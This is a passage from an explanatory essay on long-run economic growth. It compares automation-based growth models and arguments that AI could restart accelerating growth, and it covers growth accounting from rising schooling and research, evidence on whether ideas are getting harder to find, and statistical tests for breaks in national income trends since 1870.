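1 ÷ Y = b² ÷ (M × K) + (1 − b)² ÷ L

The last term answers Uzawa's puzzle because it shows how progress that consists entirely of new uses for machines can be labour-augmenting. When machines take over a task, the same workers concentrate on the remaining tasks, which has the same effect on that term as hiring more people. Effective labour is L ÷ (1 − b)², so if the share of tasks that people do shrinks by 1 percent a year, effective labour per worker grows by about 2 percent a year.

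Automation also spreads the existing machines over more tasks, which reduces effective capital, M × K ÷ b². Suppose the share of tasks done by machines, b, rises from 40 to 40.6 percent in a year. Effective capital then falls by about 3 percent, and a 3 percent rise in machine productivity, M, offsets this. Output and capital per worker can then both grow 2 percent a year while capital's share of income stays constant. That share would rise if machines did not improve and fall if they improved faster.

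The model fits the history of inventions better than Solow's does. In it, automation sustains the growth rate, so a long run of automating technologies can occur without growth accelerating.

But steady growth still depends on the pace of automation. In the simplified example, the share of tasks left to people has to shrink by the same percentage every year. If it shrank by 2 percent a year instead of 1, income per person would eventually grow by about 4 percent. Jones and Liu go further by making automation itself an outcome of innovation. Steady growth also requires that some tasks be left to people. If b reached 1, the labour term would disappear, and growth would depend only on how quickly machines could produce more and better machines.

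Jones and Tonetti build a model from similar components but get a different result. In their model, automation also speeds up research, which produces the ideas that make further automation possible. When they fit it to American data since 1950, growth accelerates slowly for at least the next 50 years instead of staying balanced. Both models are compatible with a nearly constant growth rate in the past, so we cannot tell from that rate alone which one describes the future.

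## The view that accelerating growth stalled and could resume

Growth in world output accelerated for thousands of years before settling at its present steady rate. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, and Tom Davidson, in his report for Coefficient Giving, treat the past century of steady growth as an interruption of that acceleration. So do Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), of the research group Epoch AI, in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*. They argue that growth stopped accelerating when higher output no longer led to more people, and that AI could take the place of those additional people.

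### Shrinking doubling times

Christiano's case starts from how long the world economy takes to double. The first three rows of the table come from AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), and the rest follow from DeLong's and the IMF's growth rates.

| Period | Years for world output to double |
|---|---|
| 10,000–4000 BC | 6,000 |
| 4000–3000 BC | 1,000 |
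| 1300–1600 | 300 |
| 1500–1800 | about 170 |
| 1800–1900 | 39 |
| 1900–1950 | 26 |
| 1950–1975 | 13 |
| 1975–2000 | 18 |
| 2000–2019 | 19 |
| 2024–2025 | 21 |

The fall was not smooth. In the same estimates, output did not double at all in the 1,200 years before 1300.

According to AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, each doubling of output during the long acceleration raised the growth rate by roughly 40 to 70 percent. World output grew about twentyfold between 1950 and 2019. If the earlier pattern had held, growth would have risen from 2.7 percent a year to at least 12 percent, but it averaged 3.7 percent after 2000.

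The blogger Scott Alexander set out Christiano's explanation in *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* (2019) and credited Christiano with most of the good ideas. Part of the explanation goes back to Heinz von Foerster, who in 1960 fitted an accelerating curve to world population. The curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, a date he meant mostly as a joke. Population fell below the curve in 1961.

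### The feedback between people and ideas

For most of history, better technology made populations larger but not richer, because they grew until they had used up the extra food. Larger populations then produced more ideas, which improved technology further.

The idea production function shows why this makes growth accelerate. In its simplest form, with λ and φ both equal to 1, it is dA/dt = δ × S × A. If population rises in proportion to technology, and a fixed share of people come up with ideas, then S is proportional to A and the equation becomes

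dA/dt = c × A²

The growth rate is c × A, so it doubles whenever technology doubles. Going from A to 2A takes

1 ÷ (c × A) − 1 ÷ (c × 2A) = 1 ÷ (2 × c × A)

years. Going from 2A to 4A takes 1 ÷ (4 × c × A) years, which is half as long. In Alexander's example, the world has 100 million people in AD 1 and takes 1,000 years to reach 200 million. It then has 400 million in 1500, 800 million in 1750 and 1.6 billion in 1875, and reaches infinity before 2000.

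Population growth could not have kept accelerating indefinitely, because women can have only so many children. Christiano suggests that in England technology began to outpace the fastest possible population growth around 1650, and from then on incomes rose as well. Later, people in rich countries began having fewer children as they grew richer. Davidson dates this change, the demographic transition, to about 1880.

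After that, S no longer depended on A. With S constant, growth is constant too, as in Romer's model. People still spent extra income on machines such as tractors, but Alexander points out that these machines can't invent things.

### How AI could restore the feedback

Davidson imagines robots that can do any job a person can do, at lower cost. Total labour is then human labour plus robot labour, and firms can spend output on building more robots. More output leads to more workers and researchers, as it did before 1880, but factories now supply them, so human fertility no longer limits their number.

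Erdil and Besiroglu work out how strong the feedback has to be. Suppose machines do all the work, so that output is

Y = A × K^β

where K includes AI workers and the computers they run on. American data suggest that a 1 percent rise in research effort eventually raises A by about 0.32 percent. If an economy doubles both its capital and its research effort, it therefore multiplies output by 2^(β + 0.32). With β equal to 1, output rises 2.5-fold, which pays for more than another doubling of both, and growth accelerates. If β is below 0.68, output less than doubles and the feedback fades.

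The same calculation helps explain why growth has not accelerated over the past century. When the number of workers does not respond to output and capital's exponent is about one third, doubling capital and research effort raises output only about 1.6-fold. So even if ideas get much harder to find, whether growth accelerates depends on whether labour can grow along with output. Davidson concludes from several growth models that the demographic transition, rather than the growing difficulty of research, ended the acceleration.

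Erdil and Besiroglu also show that growth could exceed 30 percent a year without any new ideas. They estimate that hardware powerful enough to match a human brain costs about $15,000. If software could use this hardware as efficiently as a brain does, an economy that saved a fifth of its income could build AI workers fast enough to grow by 30 percent a year. Growth would jump to this higher rate and stay there. The result depends heavily on the cost of each worker, since at $150,000 the economy would have to save all of its income to grow that fast.

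Christiano expects AI to speed up growth in stages, with world output doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 percent a year, so on this view people would have some warning, whereas Hanson's sudden jump would give them barely any. AI Impacts checked whether earlier accelerations had been as gradual and found only two apparent exceptions, both before 3000 BC.

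### Does the timing fit?

World population growth peaked in the third quarter of the twentieth century, but the growth rate of frontier income had levelled off by about 1900. If everyone in the world contributes to new ideas, growth at the frontier should have kept accelerating for another half century.

Alexander answers that most new technology comes from a few advanced countries, whose populations levelled off earlier. He dates the end of the acceleration to about 1900 for Britain and about 1960 for the world. This is reasonable, but it means that the feedback didn't drive the last stretch of world acceleration. Much of the postwar boom was catch-up growth and population growth in poorer countries, so the 13-year doubling time in the table is a poor guide to where the older trend was heading.

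The American record is harder to reconcile with the theory. Output per person seems to have grown no faster from 1869 to 1929 than in the two decades before the Civil War. By Davidson's dating, the feedback continued until about 1880, so growth should have been speeding up. But the early figures are uncertain, and the United States is an imperfect test because it is a single country that borrowed much of its technology from Britain.

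Research effort kept rising throughout the twentieth century, so the simple equation wrongly predicts accelerating growth. The theory therefore has to include diminishing returns to research, as Jones's does. The broken feedback then explains why growth stopped accelerating, but not why it stayed near 2 percent. To keep growth near that rate, research effort had to keep rising at about the right pace for other reasons, such as more schooling and a larger share of people working in research.

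Davidson accepts this. He thinks there is about a 75 percent chance that population growth ultimately explains the recent period of exponential growth, and he expects growth to slow this century without major progress in AI. In that case, his forecast is much the same as that of people who think rising inputs have sustained growth. They disagree about what happens if machines can do the research.

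He also considers a rival explanation by the economist Pietro Peretto, in which market forces keep growth steady. Research has increasing returns in Peretto's model, but higher profits attract new firms, which divides research spending among more of them. If something like this has kept growth near 2 percent, adding many more AI researchers might lead to more firms instead of faster growth. But the model requires the number of firms to grow faster than the population, and it implies that banning new firms would send output to infinity. Davidson finds both implausible, and the model only slightly raises his expectation of steady growth.

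### Doubts about the ancient data

The evidence that growth accelerated before 1500 is very weak. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced the population estimates in the economist Michael Kremer's classic 1993 paper. As far as he could tell, the figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all came from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Income estimates are no better. Asterisk's *GDP We Really Don't Know How Good We Have It* quotes the economic historian Gregory Clark, who called Maddison's figures for the years before 1820 "as real as the relics peddled around Europe in the Middle Ages".

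Garfinkel is confident that growth rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but he found almost no evidence that this rise continued an older trend. A one-off change fits the evidence at least as well.

In his reply, Christiano conceded part of the point. One of his calculations shows how much the case for early acceleration depends on the population estimate for AD 1. If population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, growth at the same rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it by 13,000. That is far too much, so growth must have been slower earlier. But if the AD 1 estimate is too low and population only doubled by 1500, the same calculation gives a believable increase of about a hundredfold, and the figures no longer show any acceleration before 1500.

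Christiano still prefers continuous acceleration because a model with three separate exponential modes has more adjustable parameters and, he thinks, fits the better data after 1500 very badly. But his reply doesn't rule out a version of Garfinkel's alternative in which the world went through a single slow transition over several centuries, since growth after 1500 would have risen gradually in that case too.

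Coefficient Giving cites one piece of evidence that doesn't rely on ancient growth rates. Kremer compared five regions that had little or no contact with one another for thousands of years. Their levels of technology in 1500 ranked in the same order as their populations in 10,000 BC, which had a 1 in 120 probability of happening by chance. But other differences between the regions could produce the same order, since Eurasia, for instance, may have started with better plants and animals to domesticate than Australia.

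Garfinkel also warns that Kremer's model may no longer predict accelerating growth if a key parameter is estimated from more recent data. Erdil and Besiroglu's condition is also sensitive to the numbers used. In a farming economy people and tools can multiply but land can't, so β equals one minus land's exponent. With 0.32 for ideas, growth accelerates if land's exponent is 0.25, because doubling everything except land multiplies output by 2.1. If land's exponent is 0.4, output rises only 1.9 times and growth slows. The 0.32 figure comes from modern American research and may be quite wrong for ancient farmers, but so far it is the main evidence that the feedback would be strong enough to accelerate growth with AI.

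The argument that AI could accelerate growth does not depend on the ancient record, though. Erdil and Besiroglu say their basic argument would remain persuasive even if the theory were a poor account of economic history. If Garfinkel is right, his criticism undermines only the claim that such a feedback has already driven growth for ten thousand years.

### Is 30 percent growth plausible?

Davidson argued that growth has already risen tenfold once, from 0.3 to 3 percent a year, so another tenfold rise, to 30 percent, would have a precedent. Benjamin Jones, who co-wrote the 2024 model in which continuing automation keeps growth balanced, reviewed Davidson's report and judged 30 percent growth very unlikely. He replied that the multiple depends on the starting rate. Starting from 0.03 percent, growth has risen a hundredfold, and the same reasoning would make 300 percent plausible. The historical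 record more reliably shows a rise of about 3 percentage points.

Davidson agreed that he should put less weight on the multiple, but pointed out that an economist in 1600 could have used the same argument to dismiss 3 percent growth. The precedent is therefore little more than a reason not to rule out 30 percent growth.

Jones also noted that 25 years of 30 percent growth would multiply income about 700-fold, while American income today is only about 100 times what people need to survive. Firms would have to replace most of their equipment every few years, and owners and workers who stood to lose from this would resist. Davidson suggested that much of the increase could come from giving everyone what rich people already consume. Jones answered that this would be catch-up growth, and that poor countries lag mainly because of corruption, conflict and weak property rights, problems that AI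 doesn't obviously solve.

His main objection concerns weak links, the tasks that limit output however cheap the others become. By his calculation, income would rise only 50 percent if AI did half of all tasks with infinite productivity. Davidson assumed that tasks could substitute for one another more easily and calculated a fourfold increase. Growth of 30 percent a year would produce a 50 percent gain in about a year and a half and a fourfold gain in about five years. So on either assumption, decades of explosive growth would require AI to keep taking over the remaining tasks.

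### How likely the participants think it is

The innovation economist Matt Clancy debated the question with Besiroglu in *The Great Inflection?* in 2023. They agreed to discuss AI that could do most or all of what people do, and they defined explosive growth as at least ten times the average rate of the past century, sustained for a decade. Besiroglu gave explosive growth a 65 percent chance, and Clancy gave it 10 to 20 percent.

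Clancy accepted that the models imply very fast growth but doubted that they still apply so far outside the conditions economists built them to explain. Ten years of growth at 20 percent a year would produce about 90 years' worth of ordinary progress. He also expected "a billion little bottlenecks". Crops and clinical trials take time, many jobs leave no data for a machine to learn from, and regulators have to approve new drugs and aircraft. He thought that none of these would stop explosive growth alone, but that together they probably would.

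Besiroglu answered that labs could run many experiments at once, and that the possible gains would give governments a strong reason to change their rules. He argued that past automation replaced small parts of production and needed engineers to redesign everything around it. A general AI system could take over many tasks at once, and companies could add computing power much faster than they could train engineers. Clancy called many of these answers speculative, which is fair, since nobody has yet run an economy that way. But Clancy's expectation that the bottlenecks would add up is also a judgement, and he did not estimate how much each would slow growth. Besiroglu ended by suggesting a range of 25 to 75 percent.

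Published estimates look further apart than they are, because some assume that advanced AI exists and others include the chance that it never arrives.

| Source | Probability | Event | Assumes advanced AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2021 | above 10% | World growth above 30% a year by 2100 | No |
| Davidson, 2021 | above 33% | The same | Yes |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023 | about 50% | Widespread automation, then growth above 30% by 2100 | No |
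| Besiroglu, 2023 | 65% | Ten times past growth for a decade | Yes |
| Clancy, 2023 | 10–20% | The same | Yes |

Besiroglu also thought such AI was about 80 percent likely to arrive this century. Multiplying this by 65 percent gives 52 percent, which matches his estimate with Erdil. Multiplying Clancy's figure by the same 80 percent gives 8 to 16 percent, close to Davidson's lower bound.

Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, has since shortened his timeline. In an earlier interview with Patel, he and Besiroglu expected artificial general intelligence to take another three decades. By November 2026, his median date for full automation was 2040, as Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*.

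Much of that discussion was about a faster feedback loop that doesn't pass through the wider economy. In a "software-only singularity", AI systems speed up AI research using a roughly fixed stock of computer chips, and that research produces better systems that speed it up further. Erdil gave this a 10 to 20 percent chance within three years. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put it above 50 percent. If Erdil is right that this is unlikely, the feedback will mostly have to work through economic output, and each round will take as long as companies need to build more chips, power plants and factories.

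## The view that rising inputs have held growth up

Between 1940 and 1993, the share of American adults who had finished high school rose from less than a quarter to more than 80 percent, and the share with four years of college rose from about 5 percent to more than 20 percent. The share of American workers doing research and development (R&D) tripled between 1950 and 1993, to about 0.75 percent. In almost any growth model, changes like these speed up growth, at least for a time, yet growth stayed near 2 percent.

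*Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (Jones 2002) concludes that growth would have been much slower without increases in schooling and in the share of workers doing research. These increases can't continue forever, because people can't spend more than their whole lives in school and no more than the whole workforce can do research. On this view, 2 percent growth is temporary, even though it has lasted since 1870.

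Jones calls such a period a constant growth path, as distinct from a balanced growth path, which can last forever. Suppose that in Solow's model the investment share of output grows 1 percent a year, rising from 12 to 24 percent over 70 years. With α at one third, this adds about half a percentage point to annual growth once capital has adjusted. The extra growth looks steady until the investment share stops rising, and then it fades.

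### The accounting, step by step

The 2002 accounting covers 1950 to 1993 and starts from this equation:

output per hour = (K ÷ Y)^(α/(1−α)) × s × h × A

Here s is the share of workers who make goods instead of doing research, h is skill per worker, and A is still the stock of ideas. The four terms add up to the growth rate of output per hour, which was 2.00 percent a year.

The first three terms come from data. The ratio of capital to output fell slightly, which subtracted 0.07 points. The move of workers into research subtracted 0.01. Average schooling among adults rose from about 8.5 to 12.5 years, and wage studies suggest that each extra year makes a worker about 7 percent more productive. Four years at 7 percent is 28 percent, or 0.63 points a year. A is the remainder, 1.46 points.

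Jones next divides the growth of ideas between a larger workforce and a larger share of workers doing research. He counts scientists and engineers in France, West Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom as well as the United States, because American firms use ideas from abroad. The number of these researchers grew 4.8 percent a year, with total employment in the five countries growing 1.2 percent and the share of workers doing research growing 3.6 percent. Jones leaves out other countries because their measured research was too small and their early data too poor.

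To turn these rates into contributions to growth, he needs γ, the percentage by which productivity eventually rises when research effort rises by 1 percent. If both have grown steadily, γ is the ratio of their growth rates, 1.46 ÷ 4.83, or 0.30. His statistical estimates range from about 0.05 to 0.33. Multiplying these estimates by employment growth puts the workforce's contribution at 0.06 to 0.40 percentage points, or 3 to 20 percent of growth.

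He then repeats the exercise, this time assuming that the economy was on a constant growth path. He sets γ to 0.27, the value that makes the contributions add up to exactly 2.00. Schooling and the rising share of researchers then account for 80 percent of growth, and the growing workforce for 16 percent.

Two later versions follow the same approach. *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (Fernald and Jones, 2014) extended the period to 2007. In 2022 Jones published a rougher calculation for GDP per person, which added the rise in the share of Americans with jobs, from about 55 to 62 percent, and the better allocation of talent as discrimination against women and Black Americans declined.

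| Contribution to growth (points a year) | 2002 version | 2014 version | 2022 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schooling and skills | 0.63 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Larger share of people in work | – | – | 0.2 |
| Better allocation of talent | – | – | 0.3 |
| Larger share of workers in research | 0.97 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Growth of population or workforce | 0.32 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Capital and shift of workers | 0.08 | about 0 | 0 |
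| Total | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The contribution of skills halves between the first two versions, even though schooling itself did not halve, because Fernald and Jones use the Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure of workforce quality. That measure also reflects age and experience, and it grows more slowly than schooling alone. Whatever growth remains is attributed to ideas, so a smaller figure for skills means a larger one for research.

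In 2002 Jones measured the growth of research and solved for γ. In 2022 he instead assumed that γ was one third and that the workforce grew 1 percent a year, then solved for growth in the share of people doing research, which came out at 2 percent a year. Jones acknowledges that one known quantity (the contribution of ideas) can't determine two unknown ones. The similar results are therefore weaker confirmation than three separate measurements would be.

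The 0.3 points for better allocation are also uncertain, because they come from research on who enters which occupation. Other research finds that American manufacturing has become worse at directing resources to productive firms, although at least two thirds of that decline may be measurement error. If allocation did not improve overall, the 0.3 points would count toward research and population instead.

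### How well the research contribution is measured

Older studies of R&D give an independent check because they don't work backwards from total growth. They estimate the return to society from R&D spending, usually 20 to 50 percent a year. The United States spends roughly 2 to 2.5 percent of GDP on R&D. Multiplying the two gives 0.4 to 1.25 percentage points of growth, or 0.6 to 1.9 points after Jones converts them to the units of his accounting. His figure for ideas in the second calculation, 1.29 points, is within the converted range.

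The check is helpful but imprecise. The Bureau of Labor Statistics left out federally funded research and assumed that R&D loses value over time, so its preferred estimate was only 0.2 points before conversion. An estimate that low would leave most of the growth in A unexplained. Jones calculated that even if a quarter of all growth came from sources outside his model, schooling and research intensity would still explain at least 60 percent.

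The count of researchers could be too low or too high. The official definition covers science and engineering work that requires a college degree, so it probably missed the young Steve Jobs and Bill Gates. It also misses most of the effort of starting a company. But firms have increasingly organised research into formal departments, so some of the measured growth in researchers may be work that people were already doing under another name.

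If the share of workers in research really grew only half as fast as the data show, γ rises to 0.43 and the workforce's contribution rises from 16 to about 25 percent. If the share did not rise at all, the growing workforce accounts for all 1.29 points, and growth of about 1.3 percent a year could continue as long as the workforce kept growing at its old rate. So this view depends heavily on whether the increase in research is real. Jones concedes that correctly measured research intensity may not have risen. But other indicators also point to a large increase. Inventors' share of the American workforce more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2020, according to the Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*.

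### Are ideas getting harder to find?

If rising research effort has only kept growth steady, each researcher must now add less to the growth rate than before. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, tested this for the whole economy and for particular technologies. They defined research productivity as

research productivity = growth rate of productivity ÷ number of researchers

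In the American economy as a whole, the effective number of researchers has risen about twentyfold since the 1930s, while TFP growth has stayed the same or fallen. Research productivity is therefore at most a twentieth of what it was then.

An economy-wide figure could be misleading if research had spread to new industries while remaining just as productive in the old ones. Bloom and colleagues therefore also studied single technologies, including computer chips. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows by 35 percent a year. They used the R&D spending of dozens of semiconductor firms to estimate that the research effort behind this steady rate grew 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, which means research productivity fell by about 7 percent a year.

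They found the same pattern in farming. Yields of major American crops grew about 1.5 percent a year between 1969 and 2009, while research to improve them grew 6-fold to 24-fold, depending on the crop. They also found falling research productivity in work on cancer and heart disease and in data on individual companies.

Moore's law is the most famous case and one of the mildest. Chip density rose more than three-million-fold over the period, so each doubling raised the effort needed for the next one by only about 15 percent. For the economy as a whole, Jones derives a φ of about −2 from the same evidence, which implies that each doubling of productivity multiplies the research needed to keep growth steady by about eight.

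Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on an earlier draft, asks why the chip result should surprise anyone. It argues that going from 32 million to 64 million times the original density adds far more density than the first doubling did, so it's unclear why it should take the same number of people. This is a reasonable objection to the word "harder", but the accounting doesn't depend on that word, because 2 percent growth is itself a proportional rate and sustaining it has required more and more researchers.

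### What patents show

A more serious objection is that productivity is a poor measure of ideas. Jones himself points out that TFP fell for two decades in Italy and Spain, where people clearly did not forget what they knew. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* gives the example of better seeds that farmers don't buy, perhaps because trying them is risky. Yields would then stagnate even though the research had succeeded. The objection is weaker for Moore's law, because chip density measures what firms managed to make, whether or not anyone used the chips well.

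Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, linked patents to census records for American firms from 1977 to 2021. They examined separately how research spending relates to patents and how patents relate to growth.

Patents per inflation-adjusted research dollar rose, and so did breakthrough patents per dollar. Breakthrough patents are those whose text differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones. In the late 1970s, a firm that raised its R&D spending by 10 percent typically obtained about 2.6 percent more patents, and by the 2010s about 4.8 percent more. The link from patents to growth also strengthened. When a firm's stock of patents grew 10 points faster over five years, its sales per worker grew 1.2 points faster at the start of the period and 3.7 points faster at the end. But the part of firms' growth that their own patents, size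 and age don't explain declined after the early 1990s.

Fort and colleagues suggest that ideas may now spread less easily between firms. Asterisk attributes the weakness to markets more generally, citing evidence that less productive firms have gained market share from more productive ones. If this is right, stronger competition could raise growth without more researchers.

Patents cover only some ideas, and Fort and colleagues acknowledge that unpatented ideas might matter more and might be getting scarcer. Their statistical controls remove the effects of patent policy changes that apply to all firms alike, but those changes can still distort the simple count of patents per dollar.

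The two sets of results also measure different things. Suppose each research dollar produces 50 percent more ideas than it used to, but the stock of ideas has tripled. Each dollar then adds only half as much to the growth rate of ideas. So individual ideas can become easier to find while steady percentage growth still requires more research. The patent results are evidence against the steepest estimates of diminishing returns, under which even the number of new ideas per researcher falls. They are also a good explanation for part of the recent slowdown, but research effort had already been rising for decades without speeding up growth.

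*The Rising Returns to R&D* (Ando, Bessen and Wang, 2025) suggests another way productive research might fail to speed up the economy. It finds that research in American manufacturing raised firms' productivity more and more between 1976 and 2018, but that innovations also became obsolete faster. A firm can earn a high return by making a rival's product worthless, but society then needs more research just to replace what it loses.

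Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, instead question the use of headcount to measure research effort. If the most able people enter research first, a growing research sector has to recruit less able ones, and output per researcher falls even if ideas are no harder to find. They conclude that this effect explains a substantial part of the measured decline and would end once the sector stopped expanding. If so, effective research effort rose less than the headcount, and each unit of effort contributed more than the headcount implies. As in the calculation with slower research growth, this raises the share of growth that could last.

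### Why would temporary forces add up to a steady rate?

Asterisk argues that it would be "an incredible coincidence" if policies, wars and educational booms always combined to produce the same growth rate. The objection is especially strong here because this view attributes steady growth to several separate increases in inputs, each of which has to end.

Jones answered in 2002 that steady growth requires no coincidence if schooling and research each rose steadily. Average schooling rose by a little under a year per decade through the twentieth century, and engineers became a steadily larger share of the workforce from 1900. This is a good answer for the twentieth century, but it doesn't explain why schooling and research rose so evenly. Jones suggests that a more open and developed world economy made research more profitable, which could explain a rise but not its pace.

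The nineteenth century is harder to explain this way, since school enrolment rose only modestly in the fifty years before 1900. Jones cites 1977 work by the economic historian Paul David, who found that much of America's growth in that century came from a rising rate of investment in physical capital, which he called a "grand traverse". When it ended, schooling and research replaced it, and growth did not fall. This shows that a temporary source can support growth for decades. But it also makes the coincidence larger, because the new sources had to add about as much growth as the old one had, and it weakens the forecast of a slowdown, because another source could replace the current ones.

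Growth looks steady partly because a logarithmic chart hides some of its variation. If the contributions of schooling, research intensity and the workforce each varied independently by about 30 percent from one era to the next, they would often offset one another, and total growth would typically vary by about 0.36 percentage points. The actual rates for 1870–1929, 1950–1973, 1973–1995 and 1995–2007 have a standard deviation of 0.34 points. Changes in research growth also have a limited effect because γ is only about 0.27.

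So forces that varied quite a lot could have produced the differences between these periods. But the calculation assumes that each force's average contribution stayed the same throughout, and the shift from investment to schooling and research shows that it didn't. The lack of a large upward or downward trend in growth over 150 years remains partly unexplained. The main alternatives also require some luck, either in the size and timing of new technologies or in φ being very close to 1.

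## Tests for breaks in the growth trend since 1870

Jones (1995), in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, fitted a straight line to the logarithm of American income per person from 1880 to 1929 and extended it to 1987. The line predicted 1987 income to within about 5 percent, ending slightly too high. Growth averaged 1.81 percent a year up to 1929 and 1.75 percent afterwards.

Jones used this result to argue against models in which more schooling, investment or research permanently raises the growth rate, since many of these inputs had risen a great deal.

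His formal tests also found no change, but they were not very precise. His best estimate of the drift in the growth rate was +0.013 percentage points per decade, which is effectively zero. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from −0.25 to +0.28 points per decade, and a drift at the top of that range would add almost 3 points over a century. Growth was 0.1 points faster from 1950 to 1987 than from 1880 to 1929, but the interval for this difference ran from −1.69 to +1.88. Annual growth swings so widely that these data can't rule out a doubling of the underlying rate.

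The forecast also looks less accurate with newer data. In 1995 Jones used older editions of Maddison's series. The rates Jones published twenty years later imply growth of about 2.3 percent a year from 1929 to 1987, which would make the forecast about a quarter too low.

### Four kinds of path

Economists usually choose between four descriptions of long-run income, all of them on a logarithmic scale:

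- **Linear trend:** income fluctuates around one straight line and always returns to it.
- **Level shift:** the line moves up or down once and keeps its slope, so income is permanently higher or lower but grows at the old rate.
- **Trend break:** the slope itself changes, and with it the long-run growth rate.
- **Unit root:** there is no line to return to, because shocks never fade.

The difference between the first and the last depends on a single number. Let u be the gap between income and its trend line, in percent. Then

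u this year = α × u last year + new shock

If α is 0.8, a recession that pushes income 10 percent below the line leaves a gap of 3.3 percent after five years and 1.1 percent after ten. If α is 1, which is called a unit root, the gap stays at 10 percent until another shock changes it. The standard test, named after David Dickey and Wayne Fuller, assumes that α is 1 and rejects that assumption if income returns to its trend quickly enough.

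Income with a unit root can grow by 2 percent a year on average and still never return to its pre-depression trend, so a unit root does not mean that the growth rate has changed. But it does make past growth a less reliable guide to the underlying rate, because a few large shocks can permanently alter the average.

A trend break is easy to mistake for a unit root. Suppose income grows 1 percent a year for 60 years and then 3 percent a year for the next 60. The best-fitting single trend line has a slope of 2 percent a year. Income starts about 30 percent above that line, is about 30 percent below it when growth speeds up, and ends about 30 percent above it again. It stays below the line for 60 years in a row, which looks like the effect of a shock that does not fade. The opposite mistake is also possible, because a series with a unit root wanders, and anyone free to choose the break dates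 can usually describe its path as a few straight segments.

### Steady in North America, faster elsewhere

Ben-David and Papell (1994), in *The Great Wars, the Great Crash, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, tested sixteen rich countries with Maddison's data up to 1989. They rejected a unit root only for the United States when they assumed an unbroken trend, but for eleven of the sixteen countries when they allowed each one break, at whatever date gave the strongest evidence against a unit root.

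Most of the breaks came during a world war, and the American one came in 1929. Income usually fell sharply and then grew about two and a half times as fast as before. Recovery from war explains some of this, but growth stayed more than twice as fast as before the break even after countries had regained their old trend lines. Countries where income fell more also tended to speed up more. Ben-David and Papell link this to Mancur Olson's theory that upheavals break the power of interest groups that hold the economy back.

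The United States and Canada, by contrast, were back on their old trend lines by about 1941 and then stayed close to them. American growth did rise after the break, from 1.67 to 2.09 percent a year, a small change next to Japan's rise from 1.92 to 5.98 percent.

One break can't capture both a wartime collapse and the end of a postwar boom. Ben-David, Lumsdaine and Papell (2001), in *Unit Roots, Postwar Slowdowns and Long-Run Growth*, therefore allowed two, and could then reject a unit root for twelve of the sixteen countries. These are some of their growth rates for income per person:

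| Country | Break years | Before the first break (%) | Between breaks (%) | After the second break, to 1989 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1929, 1955 | 1.77 | 2.13 | 1.85 |
| Canada | 1908, 1928 | 1.98 | 1.76 | 2.35 |
| United Kingdom | 1918, 1945 | 1.12 | 1.13 | 2.13 |
| Australia | 1891, 1927 | 1.31 | 0.65 | 1.87 |
| France | 1939, 1974 | 1.29 | 3.49 | 1.86 |
| Germany | 1944, 1958 | 1.83 | 6.81 | 2.76 |
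| Japan | 1944, 1973 | 1.69 | 7.68 | 3.29 |
| Average of all 16 | – | 1.32 | 3.39 | 2.39 |

American growth after 1955 was only 5 percent faster than before 1929, whereas average growth across all sixteen countries almost doubled. Ben-David and colleagues warn against testing growth theories mainly on the American record. They add that they can't tell from their results whether the change in growth was lasting or part of a very long period of adjustment, and many of these countries were still catching up with the United States in 1989.

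The second American break is also hard to date. It falls in 1955 if the model allows the slope to change and in 1940 if it allows only the level to change. Allowing only level shifts is enough to reject a unit root.

In *Long run time series tests of constant steady-state growth*, Papell and Prodan (2014) directly compared three models of growth, a linear trend, a level shift and a changed growth rate, using more than 139 years of data. They found support for a linear trend in the United States and Canada, and for level shifts in three other OECD countries. In seven more OECD countries and four Asian ones, the growth rate had changed. They concluded that the evidence does not favour constant long-run growth as a general rule.

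### Whether shocks ever fade

The tests that allow for breaks compare a unit root without breaks to a trend with breaks, and leave out the possibility of a unit root and a break together. If a country's output has both, the test may reject the unit root only because of the break. Kejriwal and Lopez (2010), in *Unit Roots, Level Shifts and Trend Breaks in Per Capita Output*, also object to choosing the break date that makes the evidence against a unit root look strongest.

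They used simulations to check another common practice, testing for changes in level and slope at the same time. In series with a unit root, a 4 percent level shift and no change in slope, the joint test reported instability about 60 percent of the time. A test for a change in slope alone made this mistake about 11 percent of the time.

Kejriwal and Lopez then tested nineteen OECD countries from 1870 to 2006, first for breaks and afterwards for a unit root. Thirteen countries had clear changes in slope. Australia and Canada had a linear trend. The United States had one level shift, in 1945, and Denmark had two. France and Switzerland gave mixed results. They could not reject a unit root in any of the nineteen countries.

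The two approaches agree that the slope of the American trend shows no clear change, but they disagree about whether income returns to the trend line. This disagreement affects how much we can infer from the American average. Kejriwal and Lopez estimate the underlying growth rate at 2.06 percent a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.07 to 3.05. Over fifty years, income would grow by a factor of 1.7 at the lower rate and 4.5 at the higher rate.

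The width of their interval implies that a typical year brings a lasting shock of about 6 percent. Over the 58 years of Jones's 1929 forecast, such shocks would add up to a typical error of around 45 percent, even for someone who knew the true growth rate. An error as small as 5 percent would then have less than a one in ten chance, which counts in favour of a trend that income returns to. But the forecast's error in the newer data is about the size expected with a unit root.

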